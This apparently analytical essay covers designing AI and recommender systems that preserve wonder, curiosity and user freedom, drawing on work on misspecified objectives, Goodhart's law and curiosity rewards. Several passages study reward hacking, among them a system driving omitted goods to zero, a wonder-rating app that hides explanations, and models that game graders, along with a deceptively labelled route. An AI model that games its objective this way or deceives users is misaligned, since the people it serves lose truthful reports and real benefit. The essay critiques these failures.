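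Rearranging the formula shows that the machine stops exploring once its best option yields at least √*n*/(√*n* + 1). With 1,000 rounds left, that is about 0.97. The machine would need a little over 30 trials on average to find such an option, and would then repeat it for the remaining 960 or so rounds. The more rounds it has left, the smaller the share it spends trying anything new. With a million rounds, it would make about 1,000 trials, or a thousandth of the total.

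*Value is Fragile* (2009), also by Yudkowsky, describes an extreme case of this, a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. A simple hedonist might not object if the experience was pleasant enough. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it discovers anything, so it resembles the woman captivated by the invented lake.

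Adding novelty to a machine's goals would require defining what counts as new. Yudkowsky notes that a video game level does not become new when its pixels change colour slightly. At the other extreme, nobody should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. He thinks novelty matters for the activities in between, and that an activity is new roughly when there is still something to learn from it. A cruder definition would let a machine satisfy the goal with trivial variations, like the 59,049 sentences that all compare time to a river.

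### Would a machine get bored anyway?

A common reply is that any capable machine would behave as if it were bored, because a machine that gets stuck on one activity misses better ones. The calculation assumes that payoffs never change. If every option got a new payoff every 100 rounds, the machine would have to restart its search each time. It would search until it found an option worth about 0.91, which takes about ten trials, so it would spend roughly a tenth of its time exploring for as long as the payoffs kept changing.

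This is a good reply to the claim that exploration would die out, but the machine would still explore only where exploration raised its payoff. A mining machine might keep testing new places to dig and never do anything except dig. A video service has to keep up with changes in its viewers' tastes, but it has little reason to experiment on a viewer who has settled into watching football highlights, because his steady habits make him easy to serve. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply and answered that human boredom is one way of exploring, and not the most efficient one.

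Not everyone wants as much novelty as he does. Readers commenting on *In Praise of Boredom* mentioned people who happily play the same racing game thousands of times. The philosopher Carlsmith says some of his friends endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss. These people may be mistaken about what is good, but a designer who treats a taste for novelty as universal would be imposing it on them.

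The claim that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in a machine's goals could ruin nearly everything, is also open to doubt. In what Carlsmith considers the closest thing to a formal argument for it, two measures can agree among familiar options but diverge when a machine searches a much larger range. People might watch interesting documentaries for longer than dull ones, but out of all possible films, the one they watch longest might be a countdown that never reaches zero. Carlsmith says this does not prove that every small error is disastrous, since someone would still have to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

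Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, objects that the standard examples involve someone writing down human values and forgetting one completely. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A program that learned from photographs would also make errors, but its faces would probably have nostrils. A program that learned about flourishing from many examples would probably pick up some variety too, because good lives usually contain it. Grace also notes that the examples assume an AI that suddenly takes over and keeps its values forever. If people can keep correcting their systems, the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with the systems' growing influence.

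One commenter replied that a machine trying to maximise a learned model of human values would find and exploit errors in the model. That is a serious worry for a very powerful machine. For today's recommender systems, Grace's point about correction seems more important, because a company can change a repetitive feed next month. But the company has to notice the repetition first, and it may not if engagement is high.

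### What an incomplete objective uses up

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about objectives that omit something people value. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each of the four gets a score, and total value is the sum of the scores. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

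Suppose the service starts with a random ranking that scores 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, and that no score can fall below 0. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model because the squares of the four scores add up to 100. The total value is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, it takes attention away from the other two goods. At first this increases the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5.

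The system continues past this point because its objective has reached only 10 and can still rise. By the time the scores are 7, 7, 1 and 1, the total has fallen back to 16. The system finishes with about 7.07 for revenue, 7.07 for engagement quality and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. Moving from 7, 7, 1 and 1 to these final scores adds 0.14 to its objective and removes 2 points of value that the objective omits.

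Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every good left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a good that the goal includes.

When a good falls to its lowest level, the loss may be fairly small, as in the example, but a further theorem gives conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. The theorem assumes that the objective never changes, that more of each good is always better, that the goods compete for limited resources, and that the system optimises as far as it can. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low.

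These assumptions fit wonder and novelty only partly. More novelty is not always better, because a listener who hears only new songs will miss her favourites. The goods may also help each other for a while, as when a surprising film keeps a subscriber interested. But the model requires them to compete only once the system has made every change that benefits both.

One proposed remedy is for the system to hold the omitted goods constant while it improves the rest. In the example, this would be safe but useless, because the system could not raise the sum of the other two scores with diversity and well-being fixed at 7. The remedy also requires knowing which goods were omitted.

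Another remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step, people tell the system to increase whatever would now add the most value per unit of attention. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement quality, and switch the system off when all four scores reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updating can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with people's corrections. The guarantee also requires people to know how much they currently value each good, which is hard when the good is the chance of an unplanned meeting.

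### Too much of a good measure

The recommender example illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version for very capable systems. It studies fixed objectives based on outcomes, whether written by a programmer, learned from human feedback, or derived from a written constitution.

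One question is how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable system can pursue it safely. The objective has to describe more than one good outcome, because any single outcome may turn out to be unattainable. If the system has only a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, the objective needs to cover roughly a million good ones.

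The theorem's minimum number of bits is the length of this list multiplied by a quantity that grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer. Suppose value runs up to 1, people regard anything below 0.5 as catastrophic, and the comparison value for a machine pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001. That quantity is then about 4 bits. With a million alternatives, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such descriptions. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on the estimates used.

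The result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But human preferences tend to follow patterns. A woman who hates a feed with only cooking videos will probably hate one with only baking videos. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to cases where outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but they still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the others, and they leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

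Their paper also proves an encouraging result they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can improve on doing nothing if the machine does not pursue it too hard. In the recommender example, it was best to stop when all four scores were 5. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by ending training early. The theorem shows that a helpful amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it, and a designer who cannot measure wonder will not notice when it starts to fall.

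### The noisy television

Some researchers have tried to build curiosity into machines directly. A simple method is to reward surprise. The machine predicts what it will observe next and gets a larger reward when it gave the actual observation a lower probability. If that probability was *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. In a maze, this reward can lead a machine to open doors and look round corners, because it cannot yet predict what is there.

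The method fails if the maze contains a television showing random static. The rooms stop surprising the machine once it can predict them, but it can never learn to predict the static. Similarly, the best possible prediction for a fair coin gives heads a probability of ½, so every toss yields 1 bit of surprise. The thousandth toss is as surprising as the first, though the machine learns nothing from it. A machine rewarded for surprise could therefore watch the "noisy TV" for ever.

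The usual remedy is to reward learning progress instead. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) adopts a version associated with the computer scientist Schmidhuber. It tests the machine's old and updated models on the observations that follow the update and rewards the reduction in surprise. With the fair coin, both models average 1 bit of surprise per toss, so the reward is zero.

Now suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability starts with 1 bit of surprise per toss. Once it has learned the bias, its average surprise falls to about 0.47 bits and stays there. A reward for surprise would continue at 0.47 bits per toss, whereas a reward for learning progress would add up to the 0.53-bit improvement and then stop.

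A machine trained this way stops pursuing both static and lessons it has mastered. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of boredom, in which an activity is new if one can still learn from it. The machine also avoids the endless repetition of the earlier calculation, because repeating an activity eventually makes it unrewarding.

Learning progress is still an imperfect measure of curiosity. A machine could memorise a page of 3,000 random digits by rereading it. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits of surprise at first, so this would remove almost 10,000 bits without giving the machine any insight. Csaky's full objective subtracts penalties for observation, energy, computing and memory, which makes such memorising less rewarding if the penalties are set well.

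Forgetting creates another loophole, because the formula tests each update only on the observations that follow it. A machine may lose no reward by forgetting a subject it is not observing, and it can then earn reward by relearning that subject. Progress is also hard to measure when it is small, because a few lucky predictions can look like learning, and when it is slow, because a person may think about a hard problem for a year before anything improves.

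Csaky's paper is a research agenda that sets out five hypotheses and what would count against each. One is that better prediction tends to go together with more useful control over the world. Csaky accepts that there will be exceptions, such as events that are easy to predict but impossible to influence.

Learning progress is also a better measure of curiosity than of wonder. A machine rewarded for learning progress would quickly drop the question of why there is a universe, because working on it would earn little reward.

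A curious machine does not necessarily make its users curious. A music service designed to learn about a listener might play songs whose effect on her it could not predict, but she might learn nothing from them. Csaky stresses that curiosity depends on what a mind can sense, understand and do, and notes that someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. A service designed to help its user learn would have to measure progress against what she already knows, rather than what its own model can already predict.

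### Rewarding people's wonder

Suppose users of an astronomy app rate how much wonder they felt after each video, from 0 to 10. Software tests different selections of videos and ways of presenting them, and keeps whichever ones raise the average rating. The software could raise the average in at least three ways without doing users much good.

The app could supply spectacle. A one-minute video of colliding galaxies with a choir might reliably score 8. A slow film about how astronomers measured the distance to a star might average 6, although a few viewers would think about it for weeks. The app would learn to show more collisions, and invented ones would score just as well as real ones.

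The app could hide explanations. If viewers rate an eclipse 8 when they answer immediately and 7 after seeing a diagram of how it works, the app will remove the diagram. The explanation might have given them more to wonder at later, as it did for the girl who learned about the sizes and distances of the sun and moon. The app would not have that information, because nobody asked her a week later.

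The software could also make users easier to impress. People may judge a video partly by comparison with the ones before it, so the software could show three dull videos before the eclipse and ask for a rating only at the end. Over time, a user who has learned some astronomy may give her tenth eclipse a 4, while one who has learned nothing still gives it an 8, so the software would get higher ratings from users who did not learn.

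Nobody at the company has to intend this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the objective includes reported wonder but omits truth, understanding and the user's abilities. The software can therefore increase reported wonder by reducing the other three.

Rewarding users' learning progress would remove some of these incentives but introduce others. Suppose the app quizzes people at the start and end of each month. Someone who starts at 20% can improve by up to 80 points, while someone who starts at 80% can improve by only 20, so the app has a reason to concentrate on beginners. It might also drill facts that are easy to test. Asking users about wonder a month later would help more, since spectacle may fade from memory, but few users would answer and the app would learn slowly.

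### Terms, minimums and judgements

A designer who still wants to include these goods could add a numerical term to the objective or require a minimum level. In the recommender example, the total value starts at 16 and can reach at most 20. The table shows where the system ends up if its objective includes revenue and engagement quality and the designers add something for the other goods.

| What the designers add | Final diversity | Final well-being | Total value |
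|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity, with a fifth of the weight of revenue | 1.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Diversity, with the same weight as revenue | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| A minimum of 3 for diversity | 3 | 0 | 16.5 |
| A minimum of 3 for diversity and for well-being | 3 | 3 | 18.8 |

A numerical term for diversity works well if its weight is right. The weight sets how much diversity the system will give up for a given amount of revenue. If it is too small, the service ends up worse than it began. The term also did nothing for well-being, which the designers still left out of the goal.

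Setting a minimum for each good avoids having to specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. In this example, even rough minimums for both goods did better than the correct weight for only one. However, the system will usually supply exactly the minimum, in whatever form interferes least with its other goals. A music service that must make one song in five unfamiliar could play those songs after the listener has fallen asleep, or choose songs from a side project by the singer of her favourite band. Minimums that are too high can also be impossible to meet. In the example, requiring 8 for both diversity and well-being would make their squares add up to 128, above the limit of 100.

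Both methods depend on a measure, so they have all the weaknesses of serendipity scores and flourishing indices. Reward models learn from human judgements, so their designers don't have to define the good. Grace's comparison with faces suggests that such a model could learn features of a good life that nobody thought to write down.

What a system trained on human comparisons learns depends on what the judges see. A judge comparing two stories may reasonably prefer one about a lighthouse keeper without knowing that nine other people have received the same idea. Variety is a property of a collection, so judges would have to compare whole weeks of recommendations or whole groups of answers. They would also have to judge some of them later, to distinguish lasting interest from brief amazement. This would be much slower and more expensive than the usual comparisons.

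Judges also disagree, so a program that predicts their average judgement may serve neither the man on his allotment nor the man who lived in four countries. Strong optimisation can also turn the program's small errors into large preferences. In the earlier example, a trivial difference in reward raised one metaphor's probability from 50% to 88%. Marklund and colleagues' result includes learned objectives.

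### What the companies have written

Written principles let a designer state a goal in ordinary language, and they can describe conduct as well as outcomes. A chatbot can use the instruction "Explain the eclipse if she asks, and invite her to guess first if she has time", although it would be hard to turn into a number. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that judge outcomes from those that judge actions directly, and their theorem concerns the first kind. A rule about conduct may therefore be safer than an order to maximise wonder, provided that developers don't turn it back into a score for outcomes.

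Language models make this method more practical than it was when Yudkowsky wrote his essays. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether GPT-4's apparent ability to follow directions and respect moral limits shows that giving AI human values is easier than some researchers expected. A model trained on a lot of human writing can explain why replaying one experience forever would be a poor future, but it can explain a value without acting on it. The post stresses that the dispute was never about whether AI would understand human values.

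Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out principles for the company's Claude models, although Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith, who questioned the argument about fragile values, wrote significant parts. The document discusses curiosity as something Claude itself might have. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage saying that if Claude experiences something like curiosity when exploring ideas, this matters to Anthropic. The Decoder quotes another that encourages Claude to explore its own existence "with curiosity and openness".

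These passages describe curiosity as a trait of the model, not an effect on the user. A curious model could make its users more curious, as a teacher who is visibly fascinated by beetles may pass that on to her pupils. But the teacher may also ask all the interesting questions herself, and a chatbot that did so would leave users with less to wonder about. Instructing a model to be curious does not determine which of these happens.

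OpenAI's published principles, the Model Spec, deal more directly with users' freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, says that AI should empower people "to explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". This supports users who already want to explore, but it does less for variety, since a thousand people can be free to ask for any metaphor about time and still all get the same one, that time is a river.

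OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company does not give its models a broader mission. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them to obey a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from the company, developers and users. One reason it gives is that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

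The same reasoning would count against telling a model to promote wonder whenever it could. A user could still ask for surprises, and a developer could build a museum guide that invites visitors to guess before it explains. This respects people's choices, but it relies on them to know what to ask for. The monk could not have written the instruction that would have helped him, because he had no conception of life outside his monastery.

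The wording of a principle also does not determine how a model behaves. Two developers could both write "encourage curiosity" and train models that act quite differently because their graders interpreted the phrase differently. The graders' scores are then another proxy, and a model might learn to end every answer with a question because graders reward it. Testers could check for this by having each model use the teacher's ice cube with a group of children and counting the questions the children ask on their own.

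## Leaving room for people instead of optimising for them

If a developer trained a chatbot that made children ask more questions, some parents would be delighted, but others would ask who had decided that their children should be more curious. The objecting parents would be challenging the argument's last premise, that designers may pursue goods such as wonder and deliberation on other people's behalf.

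The usual objection to optimising for people is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's choices, without her consent, for her own good. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes is being paternalistic, even if the smoker thanks him later. The objection doesn't apply to a company that lengthens a driver's route to take her past a sponsor's café, because the company is acting for its own good, though this may be worse than paternalism.

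### Three ways to take the river road

A woman drives to work every day. Taking the river route would add seven and a half minutes to each trip, about as much as the average scenic detour added in the London walking experiment.

Suppose a navigation app sends a commuter along a slower river road and labels it "fastest route". Over 230 working days, with two trips a day, the detour would take more than 57 hours of her time. She might love the river, but the false label takes away her choice about how to spend those hours. The app also has no record that on Thursdays she has to reach the nursery before it closes. If she found out about the deception, she would stop believing the app's arrival times even on days when they were accurate.

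Drivers already follow routes they cannot explain. Linux Journal's *Engineers vs. Re-engineering* describes many cars in Los Angeles taking a maze of back streets that only locals knew well, apparently directed by the navigation app Waze. The writer could not tell whether Waze was avoiding a jam, taking some cars off the highway to help the rest, or running an experiment. Sending a driver on a longer route to help other drivers would not be paternalism, since it isn't for her own good, but while driving she could not tell it from a scenic detour or a real short cut.

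A more open app offers her the river road and tells her it takes eight minutes longer. She knows about the delay and can say no, so this is not paternalism. It could become pressure if the app asked every morning, or if refusing took four taps. Her control also has to be real. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that placebo controls, which change nothing, may make users more satisfied, while users may not notice even large effects of controls that work. A survey showing that drivers feel in control is therefore not evidence that they are.

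In another app, she has switched on a setting called "surprise me". One Tuesday it takes her along the river without telling her why. A passenger could not tell it from the secretive app, but she agreed to this, as people do when they ask friends to plan their birthday in secret. She did not agree to detours on the way to a hospital, though, and she may no longer want what she wanted three years ago. A decent version would let her set a maximum delay, cancel with one tap, and say now and then whether she still wants surprises. Some drivers would never find the setting, but the app could mention it once during installation.

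A hospital that asks every cancer patient what matters to her does fairly well on the same test, as long as it accepts "I'd rather leave it to my doctor" as an answer. Refusing to treat her until she had written a thoughtful answer would be paternalistic.

### Guidance with permission

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) try to build this kind of consent into AI generally. The sixteen contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the views are their own. They think that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has focused too much on preventing harm. A chatbot can pass every safety check and still flatter its users or give them quick answers instead of helping them understand. They want AI to actively help people flourish, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means.

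They distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". If a man who wants to learn Portuguese asks his assistant to remind him when he neglects it, the reminder is guidance he has authorised. If the company behind the assistant had decided that languages are good for people and sent everyone the same reminder, it would be imposing a goal on him.

The harder case comes on Friday at eleven, when he tells the assistant to forget Portuguese and find him some football highlights. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can resist short-term preferences when needed, if these conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. They leave open when such resistance would infringe his liberty. A reasonable rule would be to remind him once and then find the highlights, because both wishes are his and he is free to change his mind about the older one. He could also ask in advance for a stricter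 assistant, as some people lock their phones in a box with a timer. Holding him to a goal that the assistant had only inferred from his history would be much harder to defend.

Stray and colleagues describe a case where acting on an inference seems more defensible. A recommender might infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research might indicate that dieting videos harm people like her. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to withhold those videos when she asks for them. Many people would say yes, because the danger is serious and the illness may be distorting her choice. Neither reason applies to a driver who declines to take the river road, so someone who accepts paternalism in the user's case has little reason to accept it for the sake of wonder.

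Most of *Positive Alignment* is about how to build such systems. Developers would add good material to the training data as well as remove bad material, for example by including ethical traditions from more cultures. They would reward traits such as honesty separately instead of combining them into one score, so that a model could recognise a conflict between honesty and comfort. They would also train models on long interactions to teach them when to disagree, when to defer and when to step back. A memory of the user's long-term projects would help a model tell those projects from passing impulses.

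Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow people over time to find out whether an assistant works as a scaffold or a crutch. The Middlebury experiment tested something similar over a single week. Because longer studies are slow, the paper also suggests quicker signs, such as whether a user feels more competent or learns to do a task herself while getting help with it. These signs are proxies, and a model could make people feel competent simply by praising them. The paper lists wonder among the things to assess, along with humility, community and eternity, but has no test for it. It sets out a research programme and reports no trials of these methods.

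A more modest proposal is to offer guidance as a separate mode. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* reports on a 2026 position paper that calls for a mode in language models designed for longer-term outcomes, such as less regret and better self-understanding. The mode would be opt-in, so people who only want a recipe could leave it off.

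Letting communities set the goals is more complicated. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market for add-on sets of values, in which a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They say any central attempt to define the good life inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism. That seems too strong, since a public library service selects books it considers worth reading but forces nobody to borrow them. Small groups can impose goals too. A nine-year-old girl taught with the homeschooling package does not choose it, and it might leave out the subject that would have amazed her. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to be free to leave a group whose values they reject, but she cannot leave her family.

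### A machine that asks how you are

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) is an earlier attempt to combine support with respect for choice. Lehman defines machine love as action that helps people pursue their own growth, and he does not want machines to pretend to have feelings. He borrows four principles from the psychologist Erich Fromm: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. Responsibility here means being able and ready to respond to someone. On its own it could lead to paternalism, so respect has to balance it by letting people grow in their own way and for their own sake.

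Lehman tested parts of the idea in a simulated world. A simple agent moves around a grid looking for places that meet its needs, starting with food and shelter and ending with creative work. Each place attracts the agent with a set strength and satisfies a need at a set rate. When Lehman had a program redesign the grid to maximise engagement, it added many places that attracted the agent strongly but met its need for company slowly. Engagement and flourishing rose together at first, then flourishing fell. This result is unsurprising given the rules he chose, but it shows how a service can hold people's attention by satisfying them less.

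In a later experiment, a language model read a log of each agent's activities and judged whether the agent was flourishing. Some simulated users spent hours on social media because they had found a supportive community there, and the model wrongly judged that they were doing poorly. When the system could ask users how they felt, it reliably distinguished those who were thriving from those who were addicted. However, another language model played the users, following a description of how they felt. Real people may not know how a habit affects them, or may not want to tell a machine.

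To guard against over-optimisation, Lehman recommends many connected principles instead of one measure. The system should check whether it is having the effect the user wants, accept corrections, and let her opt out or replace it with another model. Developers should try several versions on a small scale, and none should become dominant. A system could also consult several accounts of loving action, favour what they agree on, and avoid anything that is deeply harmful according to any of them.

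These are sensible precautions, but relying on advice that fits every account may produce dull advice. An evening class in astronomy might be best on one account, a visit to a friend on another and a walk on a third, while an early night is acceptable on all of them. Asking the user has limits too. The man who has forgotten what he liked about archaeology would say that his football highlights suit him perfectly. Respecting his choices means accepting that answer, although the system could still mention that a nearby dig needs volunteers.

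### When a value becomes a target

Lehman's answer to a poor notion of flourishing is to keep improving it. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that a better notion would be enough. She draws on anthropology to argue that optimising for a value can damage it, even if designers have defined it well.

She gives three reasons. The first is Goodhart's law. The second is that the system will treat more as better, although courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible. The third is that by fixing a target, designers decide what a good life is while people are still working it out.

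Her main historical example is German scientific forestry. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away the undergrowth, and for a long time they got more wood. But the undergrowth had fed the soil and sheltered birds and insects. The simplified forest was more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the damage became visible only after several generations.

A target can have a best amount built in, which partly answers the objection about excess. Suppose a music service scores a playlist as 10 − (*n* − 3)², where *n* is the number of unfamiliar songs. Three unfamiliar songs score 10, while two or four score 9, so a system that maximises the score will stop at three. But somebody has to know that three is right for this listener today, and she may want none on the evening of a funeral.

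Her discussion of gifts makes a better case against optimisation. She draws on Marcel Mauss, who studied gift exchange in many societies and observed that people do not return a gift at once. The delay is part of what makes it a gift, since returning it immediately would turn it into a transaction. An app that recorded who cooked dinner for whom and prompted each friend to return the favour within a day might increase the number of dinners while making them feel like transactions. Adding a term for spontaneity to the app's objective would not help much, because the friends would still be acting on a prompt.

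Schmer-Galunder accepts optimisation for tasks such as planning a route, but says the value of relationships, care and flourishing is inseparable from the fact that nobody optimises for them. This goes too far as a general rule. A hospital can use software to find the most efficient rota and give a nurse an extra half hour to sit with a frightened patient, and the care is still hers. But if a program told her when to hold the patient's hand in order to raise a comfort score, it would take over the part whose value depends on her.

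Laukkonen and colleagues share some of these worries. They warn that optimising for a single proxy such as happiness may distort a life, and they doubt anyone could write flourishing into a fixed reward. But they want flourishing to be a technical target, with many versions that people can revise. Schmer-Galunder would rather ask which systems "leave room for values to remain living, contested, and genuinely human". Her paper doesn't say in detail how to build them.

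### Gaps and seams

Legal scholars have worked on that problem for longer. Cohen (2012), in *Configuring the Networked Self*, argues that the legal and technical rules governing how information moves have lost their balance. Part of her remedy is "semantic discontinuity", which means keeping gaps between information systems so that what one records about a person does not flow smoothly into all the others. *Symposium Summary* (2012), a post on a law blog, singles this out as a governing principle for information law and policy.

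Suppose a maths teacher performs stand-up comedy under another name, badly at first. If his school, bookshop and video service all shared one profile of him, his pupils might find the act before he was any good, and every service would start offering him joke books. With gaps between the systems, he can try comedy and give it up without telling anyone. The "play" in Cohen's subtitle can mean both what children do and the slack in a bicycle chain. Both meanings apply here, because he is trying something out and the gaps give him room to do it.

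Frischmann and Selinger, in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), reach a similar conclusion from a worry about convenience. According to Riggio's *Humanity's Halting Problem* (2018), they warn that internet technologies make life easier by taking control away from conscious decisions. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, a chapter adapted from the book, argues that several views of the good life are justifiable, so society should let people pursue different paths. This requires what they call freedom to be off, meaning not always connected, and freedom from engineered determinism, meaning from surroundings designed to make people's behaviour predictable.

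In *Is Technology Re-Engineering Humanity?* (The Economist, 2019), Frischmann says that "seamless" and "friction-free" are good aims for machines but not for people, and proposes adding transaction costs, obfuscation and "seams" to digital systems. A seam is a place where one system stops and a person has to do something before the next one starts, such as when a video service stops after each episode.

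These ideas suggest several features that designers could build:

- **An unpersonalised mode.** A news site could show everyone in a city the same front page, or list stories in order of publication. A reader would then meet stories that nobody had picked to suit her. If everyone used the shared page, however, everyone would read the same things, so a service might also offer a random selection.
- **Limits on data sharing.** A music service could keep listening records to itself and delete them after a year. The gap would be dangerous in other settings, since an emergency doctor needs to know that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Gaps belong where a missing fact costs little.
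- **Obfuscation.** A browser could hide each real search among nine random ones, so that an observer who picked one of the ten would have a 10% chance of finding the real one. The protection would weaken over time, because her real searches would share themes and the random ones would not.
- **Decisions kept out of automation.** A school could let software arrange its timetable but not choose what pupils read during their weekly hour in the library.

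None of these features requires measuring wonder, but nobody can promise that they will produce any. The pupils, for example, might spend their library hour talking about football.

### Nobody is simply left alone

One objection is that leaving things alone is also a design choice. A feed that lists posts by time gives someone who posts twenty times a day twenty times as many places as someone who posts once. A map without a recommended route still shows some streets more boldly than others. So a designer who claims only to have stepped back is still shaping what people do, and remains responsible for effects she could have foreseen.

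Ordering a list by time isn't neutral, but the best argument for it is that it gives the designer less power than a predictive ranking does. A reader can understand the order, notice who is filling up the list and mute them, but she cannot do much about a ranking based on predictions about her that she never sees. Ordering by time also doesn't change whenever the company forms a new theory of what would be good for her.

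A more serious objection is that, without automated help, some people have far fewer chances to discover things than others. One girl has parents who take her to museums and a neighbour who studies whales. Another lives in a town whose library has closed, and a recommended video is the only way she would ever hear of marine biology. The second girl would lose far more if the recommendations were turned off. Detours also affect people unequally, since ten extra minutes may be pleasant for a retired man but mean lost wages for a cleaner travelling between two jobs.

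Frischmann and Selinger can answer that the freedom to be off does not oblige anyone to be off, so the girl could keep her recommendations. They also say that each of their freedoms involves both negative and positive liberties. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, while positive liberty, as philosophers usually understand it, includes being able to act on one's own aims. On that view, society owes the girl both a way to turn the videos off and something to do when they are off, such as a library with a bus that goes there. This is a good reply in principle, but software designers cannot reopen the library. Until someone does, an open offer of unfamiliar videos is probably better for her than no videos.

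The remaining objection is that competition rewards convenience. If one video service stops after every episode and its rival doesn't, tired viewers may switch to the rival. The first service could lose money and eventually remove the stops.

This shows that companies will struggle to leave room on their own, but it doesn't show that viewers prefer the result. In *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off*, Frischmann argues that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each small step without considering where the steps lead. Saving five seconds is worth it every time, yet a viewer might never have agreed to spend her evenings as she now does. Shopkeepers can face a similar problem with Sunday opening. Each gains customers by opening, even if all would prefer a rule that kept every shop closed.

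A rule that applied to all competitors would remove the competitive disadvantage. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) complains that current regulation of recommender systems mostly concerns transparency and risk assessment, and does not require structural changes to designs that pursue engagement. The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Because people are free to ignore that option, the rule mostly avoids the charge of paternalism.

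A law banning automatic play altogether would be harder to justify. Many viewers might vote for it to protect themselves from their own habits, and for them it would resemble the timed box for a phone. But it would also bind people who never wanted that protection, including a man whose arthritis makes it painful to keep pressing the button.
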